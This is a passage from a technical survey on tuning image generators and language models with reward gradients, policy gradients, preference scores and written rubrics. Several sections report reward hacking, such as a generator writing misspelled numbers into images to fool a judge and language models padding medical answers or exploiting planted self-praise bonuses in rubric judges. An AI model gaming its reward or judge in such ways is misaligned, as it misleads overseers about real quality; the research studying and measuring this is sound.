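This is weaker evidence than a human study. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same kind of CLIP network, so they may share flaws that let the same image score too high on both. The KL penalty might also have worked better if it had covered the earlier steps, which determine the image's layout.

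### What reward gradients find

Some of the most informative experiments used rewards that nobody would want to maximize for their own sake. JPEG file size has no usable slope, so Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression and decompression as differentiable operations. Their reward was the negative squared difference between an image and its compressed copy:

r(x) = −‖x − decompress(compress(x))‖²

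Maximizing JPEG compressibility produced simple subjects on plain backgrounds, while minimizing it produced intricate textures everywhere. With longer training, the subject began to dissolve into these textures. One octopus had more than eight arms, presumably because every extra arm adds edges that JPEG compresses badly.

In another experiment, the prompt named one animal and the reward was the confidence of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that the picture showed a different one. When the prompt named a mouse and the reward was for "cat", the model drew animals with the shape of a mouse but cat-like textures. The classifier evidently relies more on texture than on shape. The attacks on perceptual metrics left no visible trace, but this one had to change what the generator draws, so the weakness it found was visible.

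A third, even simpler reward measured how much an image differed from copies of itself rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The formula has no term for colour, but the model started making stylized black-and-white images. This makes sense in hindsight, since black and white pixels differ as much as two pixels can. As with the colourfulness formula, a reader can understand every term of such a reward and still fail to predict its effect on a model.

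Clark and colleagues see fast optimizers as useful for finding gaps between a reward and what people want, which is a step towards fixing the reward. Finding a flaw after an hour of training rather than a week saves time and compute.

### Flow-GRPO and the return of policy gradients

Despite DRaFT's early advantage, much of the later work went into policy gradients. Many rewards people care about, such as whether an image contains the right number of objects, are hard to differentiate. But newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity and the sampler follows it from noise to image. The sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so its steps have no probabilities for a policy gradient to adjust.

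Flow-GRPO, which Jie Liu and others introduced in 2025, puts the randomness back. Each step becomes

next = current − Δt · velocity + (σ²/2) · slope + σ · ε

where Δt is the length of the step and "slope" is the slope of the log-probability of the current noisy image. The added noise ε spreads the images out, and the slope term pulls them back towards likely ones. In the limit of small steps, the two effects cancel, so the images at each stage have the same distribution as before. Training can then proceed much as in DDPO, with GRPO's comparison within a group, in this case several images for one prompt.

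Giving all steps the same credit is still wasteful, so TempFlow-GRPO (2026) measures the effect of one stage at a time. It generates an image without randomness, goes back to one intermediate stage, and adds noise there to create several variants. It then finishes every variant without further noise. The variants differ only in the noise added at that stage, so any difference in their rewards must come from it. The drawback is that the method has to finish and score several images for each stage.

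### Two estimates of the same quantity

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these methods, with and without reward gradients, estimate the same thing. Suppose the goal is a high average reward minus α times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal tuned model then gives a finished image x the probability

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where p is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 1, an image that scores one point higher than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it. The same form holds for a half-finished image if we replace its reward with its value V, which is roughly the average reward of the finished images it could turn into. Taking logarithms and then slopes gives

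slope of log p* = slope of log p + (1/α) · slope of V

A denoising network in effect already provides the gradient of log p, so only the gradient of V has to be estimated. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

Most of the reward-gradient methods that Lee and colleagues study make a shortcut prediction of the finished image and compute the gradient of its reward. The prediction is the average of all the clean images that the noisy one could become, so it is blurry early in sampling, for the same reason that squared error blurs restored photographs. Suppose a noisy image could become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, and either would score 7. Their average is a smeared cat with two faces, which might score 4 instead of the true value of 7. The gradient at that average may also have little to do with what would improve either clean image. The estimate is therefore biased,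 although it varies little from sample to sample.

Policy gradients finish the image and multiply its reward by the noise added at the step in question. This works because of an identity that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. For standard normal noise ε and a smooth function h,

E[ h(ε) · ε ] = E[ slope of h(ε) ]

For example, if h(ε) = (ε + 1)², both sides equal 2. We can therefore estimate the slope by averaging reward times noise, without differentiating the reward. This is why both estimates in the one-parameter example at the start averaged 6. The estimate is unbiased, but it must be divided by σ, the size of the noise, so making the noise ten times smaller makes the variance a hundred times larger.

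Bias is largest in the early sampling steps, where the image is mostly noise and the prediction is blurriest, while variance is largest in the final steps, where the added noise is tiny. Lee and colleagues found that the successful reward-gradient methods already gave little weight to early steps and the improved policy-gradient methods gave little weight to late ones, usually for other stated reasons.

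Their analysis doesn't cover DRaFT and places ReFL just outside the framework, but it suggests one reason why training on the last step alone works so well for an aesthetic score. At that step, the shortcut prediction is almost exact and the model can still adjust colour and texture. Lee and colleagues note that backpropagating through the whole sampler would remove the bias, but they consider it impractical and potentially unstable. The exploding gradients in DRaFT support that view.

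Two methods that Lee and colleagues examined train an extra network to learn the difference between the shortcut gradient and the true one. The network's output was close to zero, and removing the network saved time without hurting results. Clark and colleagues had trained a network to predict the final reward from a partly finished image, then followed the gradient of that prediction. This method beat the 50-step version of DRaFT but not the shorter ones, and its predictions were poor for the noisiest images.

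### Faster training, and a change of reward

Lee and colleagues used the framework to allocate computation to the stages where it helps. TempFlow-GRPO creates six variants at every stage. For the aesthetic score, they instead created four at the noisiest stage and more at each later one, up to ten. They skipped the last stage because its estimates were too noisy to be worth fixing. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the aesthetic score then rose faster, and KL divergence was similar at the same reward.

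For GenEval, they did the opposite and put all the variants in the first four stages. This benchmark tests whether images match prompts such as "a photo of a cat below a backpack", which depends on layout, and layout is set early in generation. They reached a score of 0.97 about five times faster than TempFlow-GRPO. That speedup is approximate because they read TempFlow-GRPO's progress off a published graph and estimated its running time. The comparison also excludes the time needed to compute the reward.

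The difference between the two rewards matters for the animal comparison because an aesthetic score depends heavily on style. This favours reward gradients, whose bias does most harm in the steps that determine content. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier reward-gradient methods had mostly been used with rewards of this kind. When they trained two such methods on a preference score with prompts that also tested content, performance dropped sharply.

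They fixed this by using the gradient of the reward at the finished image for every step, without backpropagating through the sampler, and by giving the early steps more weight again. The reward then rose substantially faster on both an older and a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Clark and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, reusing one gradient for several re-noised copies of an image, and found it unstable. They suspected that the gradient at one image was a poor approximation of the gradient at its copies. The later success suggests that the shortcut can work if the rest of the training procedure suits it. This is consistent with the conditional guarantee that Passaro and colleagues proved for their own version.

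Tuning with an approximate gradient can improve how well a model follows prompts. After a longer DRaFT-LV run on three combined rewards, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. However, two of those rewards compare the image with the prompt, while the third, the aesthetic predictor, does not. The tuned model also sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

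Combining the two kinds of gradient may turn out best. Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 method, half-order fine-tuning, that backpropagates through a short stretch of the sampler and uses a policy gradient for the rest. Its gradient estimates are unbiased and less noisy than those of a pure policy gradient, but it needs some extra memory.

### Do reward gradients invite more hacking?

Reward gradients plausibly lead a model to flawed images more readily than policy gradients do, because a policy gradient can reinforce a flawed image only after the model has happened to make one.

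But policy gradients exploit flaws in rewards too. When Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward images that compress badly, the model ended up producing pure noise. When they rewarded it for showing the right number of animals, it learned to write the number in the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted it as six. The model learned this trick without any gradient from LLaVA. It already painted letter-like shapes sometimes, and training reinforced those that raised the reward.

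DDPO also overoptimizes more ordinary rewards. In a test with four prompts, Black and colleagues trained on one preference model, ImageReward, and used the aesthetic predictor as a check. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score started to drop within 25,000 queries, although they did not consider the damage severe. The pictures they published from their main experiments understate this problem because they picked the last version of each model before it visibly deteriorated. Loss of variety also occurs without reward gradients. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) takes DDPO as its starting point.

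A fair test would compare images at the same reward or KL divergence, but the main comparisons here don't. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT and DDPO by the number of reward queries. At 200 times DDPO's speed, a small DRaFT run of 8,000 images does as much optimization as DDPO would do in 1.6 million. If the model has collapsed by then, the cause could be the reward gradient or simply the amount of optimization. Lee and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, but only to compare methods within the same family.

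In the *FAIL* experiments with a fixed critic, the policy-gradient version did worse on outside measures after the same number of steps, which suggests the opposite, if anything. But those runs weren't matched by reward either. Even matching runs by KL divergence would be imperfect, since Gao and colleagues found that two ways of optimizing the same reward model can use very different amounts of KL divergence for the same improvement.

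The theory gives some reason to doubt that the type of gradient matters much in itself. With the same reward and the same KL penalty, exact versions of both methods would have the same optimum, p*. If the reward is too high for images of octopuses with twelve arms, p* will give those images too much probability, whichever method is used. Any difference in reward hacking would have to come from bias and noise in the gradient estimates, or from how long people let training run. The difference we can measure is speed. If DRaFT needs 250 images to get as far as DDPO does in 50,000, checking the results every 1,000 images is often enough for DDPO but not nearly often enough for DRaFT.

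Better estimates don't fix a bad reward. Lee and colleagues checked their faster methods with measures they had not trained on. PickScore stayed stable during the GenEval training, and in the other validation runs, images at a given reward were at least as varied as with the older methods. But they say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

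## Image rewards from preference scores, object detectors and written rubrics

The animal experiments with Stable Diffusion kept the reward fixed and changed the optimizer. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro several times with the same reinforcement learning method but a different reward each time. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, so a reward gradient can't pass through its sampling.

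### Three kinds of image reward

The Human Preference Score (HPS) comes from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human comparisons of generated images. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Fine-tuning makes the images people preferred score higher for their prompt, so HPS combines an image's attractiveness and its fit to the prompt in a single score. ImageReward also predicts human preferences, but it uses BLIP, which combines the image and text features before scoring them.

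The detector reward uses Grounding DINO, a trained detector that looks for whatever objects a text names. Measuring a detector's average precision requires boxes that people have drawn, but here the detector scores the image, and the prompt alone defines the right answer. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", an image should score well if the detector finds both objects, with the bird above the scissors.

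The third kind of reward is a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. Hong and colleagues used one that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Such rewards use the probability the model gives each answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the normalized score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

### How each reward changed the images

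Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the right objects appeared. The images had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, and they depicted the requested objects less faithfully. The measurements for this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Training on the detector or the vision-language judge instead raised their scores steadily while HPS and the aesthetic score fell, and the model drew simple scenes centered on the named objects. This makes sense because an object is easier to detect against a plain background. Three other measures, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

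Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains on both kinds of measure. The colors were still oversaturated, possibly because the detector often gives identical scores to several images generated from the same prompt. When it does, HPS alone determines which of those images training reinforces.

Models trained with each reward, including the combination, drew deformed structures such as warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. A detector can recognize a tennis racket even when its frame has an implausible shape.

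### Damaged and undamaged images

Hong and colleagues also tested the rewards without any training. They used human judgment to assemble 202 pairs of images, each with one image that has visible artifacts and one that doesn't, both for the same prompt. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half right.

| Reward | Undamaged image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
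| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Vision-language judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS is indistinguishable from guessing and the aesthetic score is probably worse.

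HPS and the detector have similar accuracies, but they affect training differently. The detector gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs, and a tie doesn't push training toward either image. In the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it scored the undamaged image higher in 46, or 78%, nearly as often as the purpose-built ArtifactReward. HPS scored the damaged image higher in nearly half of the pairs, which reinforces the damaged image in training. For the bird above the scissors, the detector scored both images 1.0, while HPS gave 0.280 to the undamaged image and 0.299 to the damaged one.

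### A reward for artifacts

ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues developed, is the normalized probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They didn't change the model's weights, only the wording of the question, using about 200 example images with and without artifacts. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Ask the current question about the examples and collect the wrong answers.
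2. Have a language model explain the mistakes and propose new wordings.
3. Score each wording by how much probability it leads the model to give the correct answers.
4. Keep the best wordings for the next round.

The original question was only whether anything looked unrealistic. An optimized version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

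The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate. Hong and colleagues don't describe a split between the tuning examples and the 202 test pairs, so some images may have been used for both. They also don't compare the tuned version with the same model using its original question, so we can't tell how much the tuning helped.

The training results don't depend on those pairs. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each earlier reward, retrained Janus-Pro and tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades images. Consistency with the prompt counts for 70% of the score, realism for 20% and aesthetic quality for 10%. Each table cell gives the score without and then with ArtifactReward.

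| Training reward | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| Vision-language judge | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + detector | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
| Four existing rewards | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Training the larger model on HPS alone reduced its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. The aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, presumably because the colors became less vivid. On a second benchmark, ArtifactReward improved every combination except HPS plus the detector on the larger model, where the score barely changed. Models did all the grading on both benchmarks, so people still need to confirm the gains.

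Developers could go on indefinitely adding a reward for each new flaw they discover. *The Image as Its Own Reward* instead retrains the reward model alongside the generator, using reference images as good examples. The discriminator in *FAIL* works on the same principle.

### How normalization amplifies small differences

Some of the damage may come from the optimizer. After comparing each image's reward with the average for its prompt, GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give two groups of scores as an example:

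- 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390
- 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369

After normalization, both groups become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The original differences in the second group are ten times smaller and may be noise, but they affect training just as strongly.

Sun and colleagues replaced the division for each prompt with two steps. They raised the size of each difference from the average to a power above 1, keeping its sign, and then divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep the scale stable. With a power of 2, a difference ten times as large has a hundred times the effect. When they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with the same preference rewards under both methods, it scored 0.54 on GenEval with the standard method and 0.67 with the new one. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.51 and 0.53. The harm from a flawed reward therefore depends partly on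 how the optimizer treats images with nearly equal scores.

### Learning written rules from 256 comparisons

HPS gives no reason for its scores. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, replaced the single score with a list of rules in plain English. A vision-language model answers whether the image satisfies each rule, and the reward is

r(x) = w₁ · s₁(x) + w₂ · s₂(x) + …

where s is the probability of "yes" for a rule and w is the rule's weight. If a rule concerns something that the prompt didn't request, the instructions tell the judge to answer "yes".

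The method learns both the rules and the weights from 256 pairs of images with a human preference for each:

1. Gemini 3 Flash looks at the pairs, explains why people preferred one image, and turns its explanations into general rules.
2. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores every image on every rule.
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices, and the method keeps at most about 20 rules with positive weights.
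4. Gemini examines some of the pairs that these rules still rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The process then returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

If d is the preferred image's score on a rule minus the other image's score, the regression minimizes

λ · Σ|w| + Σ log(1 + exp(−Σ w · d))

The first and last sums run over rules, and the middle one runs over pairs. The middle sum is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, except that the reward must be a weighted sum of readable rules. The first sum penalizes every unit of weight, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. Requiring positive weights improved accuracy slightly. It also keeps the list interpretable, because a negative weight would mean that satisfying a rule lowered the reward.

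### Accuracy, training results and cost

Kao and colleagues compared the rules with HPSv3, a vision-language model fine-tuned on a large collection of human comparisons. On MMRB2, a benchmark of 1,000 image pairs with expert preferences, the rules matched the experts' preferences 62.5% of the time and HPSv3 matched them 59.4% of the time. But on HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules scored 63.9%.

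Much of the rules' accuracy comes from the judge model. Without any rules, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 59.4% on MMRB2 when it saw both images together, and 58.0% (counting ties as half) when it scored them separately, as training requires. With Gemini as the judge, the best rules raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.4%. HPSv3 also uses an older and slightly smaller model than Qwen3-VL-8B, so the lack of rules isn't the only reason it scored lower on MMRB2.

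The rules did better as a training signal. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, changing only the reward, and tested the resulting models on two prompt-following benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. AutoRule, an earlier method, extracts rules similarly but weights them equally.

| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
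|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on the other, while training on either set of rules raised scores on both. Except on TIIF's short prompts, AutoRule achieved most of AutoRubric-T2I's advantage over HPSv3, so having written rules mattered more than selecting and weighting them well. For one prompt, which described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the model trained on HPSv3 added a person the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

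Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The published margin of error, about four points, appears to treat all 600 votes as independent, but the votes cover only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The method uses very few labels but a lot of computation. It learns its rules from 256 comparisons, while older preference models such as HPSv2 and PickScore needed between 137,000 and 798,000. Learning the rules took two to four hours on four GPUs. Each image then needs 20 calls to the judge, about 20 times the computation of one call to a reward model of similar size. A run with 40,000 images would require 800,000 calls.

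### Reading the learned rules

Kao and colleagues published their lists of rules, so anyone can check what the reward favors. In the list learned from HPSv3's training data, the largest weight, 1.52, goes to a rule that calls for realistic and sophisticated lighting. A rule with a weight of 0.76 puts atmosphere above "literal semantic accuracy, such as text fidelity or object counts" when the image looks much better overall. A rule that requires all requested objects has a weight of 0.50, and one against omitting objects for the sake of an attractive scene has only 0.02.

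Suppose one image scores 0.9 on lighting and 0.2 on including all objects, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Counting only these two rules, their weighted totals are 1.47 and 1.21, so the reward favors the well-lit image with missing objects. Someone who cares about accuracy can see this before training and change the weights. With HPS, Hong and colleagues discovered a similar preference only by training a model and examining its images.

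A small weight still doesn't prove that a quality is unimportant, because several rules in the list overlap and the regression can divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily. Some rules are also too specific. In a list for a larger judge, the rule with the largest weight is about the texture of well-known objects, with the brushed steel of a DeLorean car as its example. That rule probably came from a single training pair.

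### Rubrics for medical and scientific answers

A general list of rules can work for images because many visual faults recur across prompts, but medical questions have more specific requirements. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, with instructions to include 7 to 20 criteria labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one essential criterion is recommending about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

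A model with 7 billion parameters was trained using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

Compared with training on the judge's scores without a rubric, the implicit version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the gain there can't come from persuading a judge. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and in this experiment GPT-4o-mini both graded it and supplied the training reward.

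A follow-up experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts compared the sources of guidance:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

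Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. The rubric added the rest.

The explicit version is more readable but did worse overall than the implicit one, in which the judge weighs the criteria in a way nobody can inspect. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must predict the model's mistakes.

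People can read the criteria in a large rubric collection, but no one is likely to check them all. The scientific set also contains about 150,000 criteria. One published example includes a criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the original question, and the rubric rewards a model for treating it as a real term.

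### How models exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether such gains are real. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked each criterion that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The researchers counted the credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

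With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. The judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied a claim, or covered a related topic instead of the specific point.

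The problem remained even when the judge checked the rubrics accurately. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel favored the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but favored the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalizes false or unwanted content, so a model can gain points by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The judges without rubrics also had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and people might weigh those faults differently.

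Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge to observe when a model began to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478, and it started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training with a self-praise bonus reduced the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. The written criteria were the same in both cases, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

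Readable criteria are therefore not reliably harder to exploit. The image experiments are encouraging, but they lasted at most 500 steps and did not compare rewards at equal KL divergence. Readable criteria more clearly help with diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues could separate a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric, which is much harder with a single unexplained score.

That makes specific repairs possible. A weighted sum lets minor points compensate for a serious omission. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, an answer that meets four optional criteria at 0.3 each but misses an essential one at 1.0 scores 55%, while an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 45%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training with this kind of reward made a model's medical answers less appropriate than they were before training, as judged by physicians' criteria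 that were not used in training. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group reversed a third of that decline, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

Other fixes change the criteria used to score the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't keep optimizing the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

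## Training language models without policy gradients

A reward model's gradient can't normally reach a language model because it can't pass through the random choice of each token. Some researchers replace that choice with a smooth approximation that lets the gradient through. Others drop the reward from training and fit the language model directly to people's comparisons of responses.

### A smooth version of a random choice

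Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The film was" and gives "awful" a probability of 0.2, "fine" 0.3 and "great" 0.5. The Gumbel-max trick makes the draw in a way that separates the randomness from the model. For each token, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise −log(−log u), and adds this to the log of the token's probability. The token with the highest total wins, and each token wins with exactly its own probability. One draw might look like this:

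| | awful | fine | great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.69 |
| Noise | −0.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | −1.91 | −0.10 | −0.49 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

"Fine" wins, and it still wins if training raises the log-probability of "great" by 0.1 and the noise stays the same, so the reward doesn't change. The output switches to "great" only after a rise of 0.39. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slope is therefore zero for almost every draw, and so is its average, although the true gradient of the expected reward is not zero. The step-shaped reward in the one-parameter example failed in the same way.

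The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, from papers that Eric Jang, Chris Maddison and others published in 2017, keeps the totals but doesn't pick a winner. It gives each token the weight

exp(total / τ) / (sum of exp(total / τ) over all tokens)

where τ is a temperature. The language model then continues from a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network, and the reward model scores a sequence of such averages. The weights change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the chain rule works from the score back to the parameters. Some of the language GANs used the same relaxation.

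Choosing the temperature τ requires a compromise. At a low τ, the weights are close to a real choice of one word, but the slope is nearly zero for most draws and very large when two totals are nearly equal, much like the steep ramp. At a high τ, the slopes avoid these extremes, but training improves the model's blends of words, which readers never see.

The straight-through estimator avoids the blends by passing the winning token to the reward model, which then scores real text. The backward pass uses the slopes of the soft weights, as if the model had written the blend. In the example, suppose the embeddings of "awful", "fine" and "great" are −1, 0 and 1. At τ = 1 the blend is 0.28, which matches none of the tokens. With straight-through, the reward model receives "fine" at 0, and the slope of its score there is s. The gradients for the three log-probabilities are −0.11s, −0.15s and 0.27s.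 If s is positive, the update makes "great" more likely even though the model did not write it. A policy gradient would use only the score of "fine" from this draw.

However, the slope at "fine" gives only a rough estimate of how "great" will score. Suppose "fine" has embedding 0, "great" has embedding 1, and the reward for an embedding e is e − 2e². The slope at 0 is 1, so the update favors "great", even though "great" scores −1 and "fine" scores 0. Gourevitch and colleagues note that a standard form of the estimator is correct on average if the reward is a linear function of its input. Deep reward models are not linear, so the estimate is biased.

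### GRADE and its variance claim

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied both versions to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a movie review positively from its first sentence or two, in at most 64 tokens. The reward came from a classifier built on the same model and trained on 5,000 labeled reviews. Each method trained the model for 250 steps, with 16 prompts per step.

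| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | 1.5 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |

The paper also states a theorem: under mild conditions, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the policy gradient. Its own table contradicts this as a practical rule. The plain relaxation, which is the estimator in the theorem, had more than a thousand times the variance of REINFORCE, and its gradients sometimes exploded. Only the straight-through version had a lower variance. The proof is a sketch that relies on an analogy with models whose outputs are continuous, and Mohamed and colleagues had already warned that neither kind of estimate has the lower variance in every case. (The text calls the same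 figures standard deviations, which leaves the size of the advantage unclear but not its direction.)

Low variance doesn't make a gradient correct either, as the step-shaped reward showed. The better evidence for the straight-through version is that its reward rose.

The high temperature may explain some of the plain version's problems. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250 steps, when it was still about 1.82. At that temperature, the weights in the example would be 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37, so the reward model was scoring heavily blended text throughout training.

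The evidence that straight-through training beats reinforcement learning is also weaker than the rewards suggest. The straight-through model ended at a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the original model, while the REINFORCE model stayed very close to it. All methods were supposed to maximize the reward minus 0.1 times this divergence. If the published figures measure this divergence, the straight-through model's penalty of about 1.1 exceeded its reward, and REINFORCE did better on the stated objective. REINFORCE could also have taken twice as many steps in the same time. PPO did worse than REINFORCE, a simpler method, which suggests that PPO's many settings needed more tuning.

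The test reward is the training classifier's score on new prompts. No person or independent model judged the continuations, so the experiment can't reveal reward hacking. Sentiment is also easy to optimize with a gradient, because swapping a few words can change it. The result shows that a reward gradient can train a language model on a short task, but it provides little evidence about long answers or subtle judgments.

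### Memory, vocabularies and missing slopes

The relaxation needs more memory than ordinary sampling because it stores a weight for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens and recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass, which was enough for outputs of 64 tokens. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens, and the backward pass would have to go through all of them. Gradients could explode over that length, as they did in DRaFT over only 50 denoising steps.

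The reward model must also have the generator's tokens in its vocabulary, because it can embed a blend of two tokens only if it has an embedding for each. Models from different developers usually don't meet this requirement because they divide text differently. Training with a policy gradient doesn't require a shared vocabulary, since the generator's output can be converted to ordinary text and then split into the reward model's own tokens.

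A relaxation cannot supply a gradient that the reward lacks. For example, the straight-through estimator can give a unit test a real program to run, but the test provides no gradient because it returns only whether the program passed.

Training a model to reason in blended tokens doesn't require a reward gradient. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) let models reason in Gumbel-softmax blends and trained them with a policy gradient on whether the final answer was right. The method treats the Gumbel noise as the action whose probability it adjusts, so the reward can be a plain yes or no. Accuracy on one attempt was 0.13 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher.

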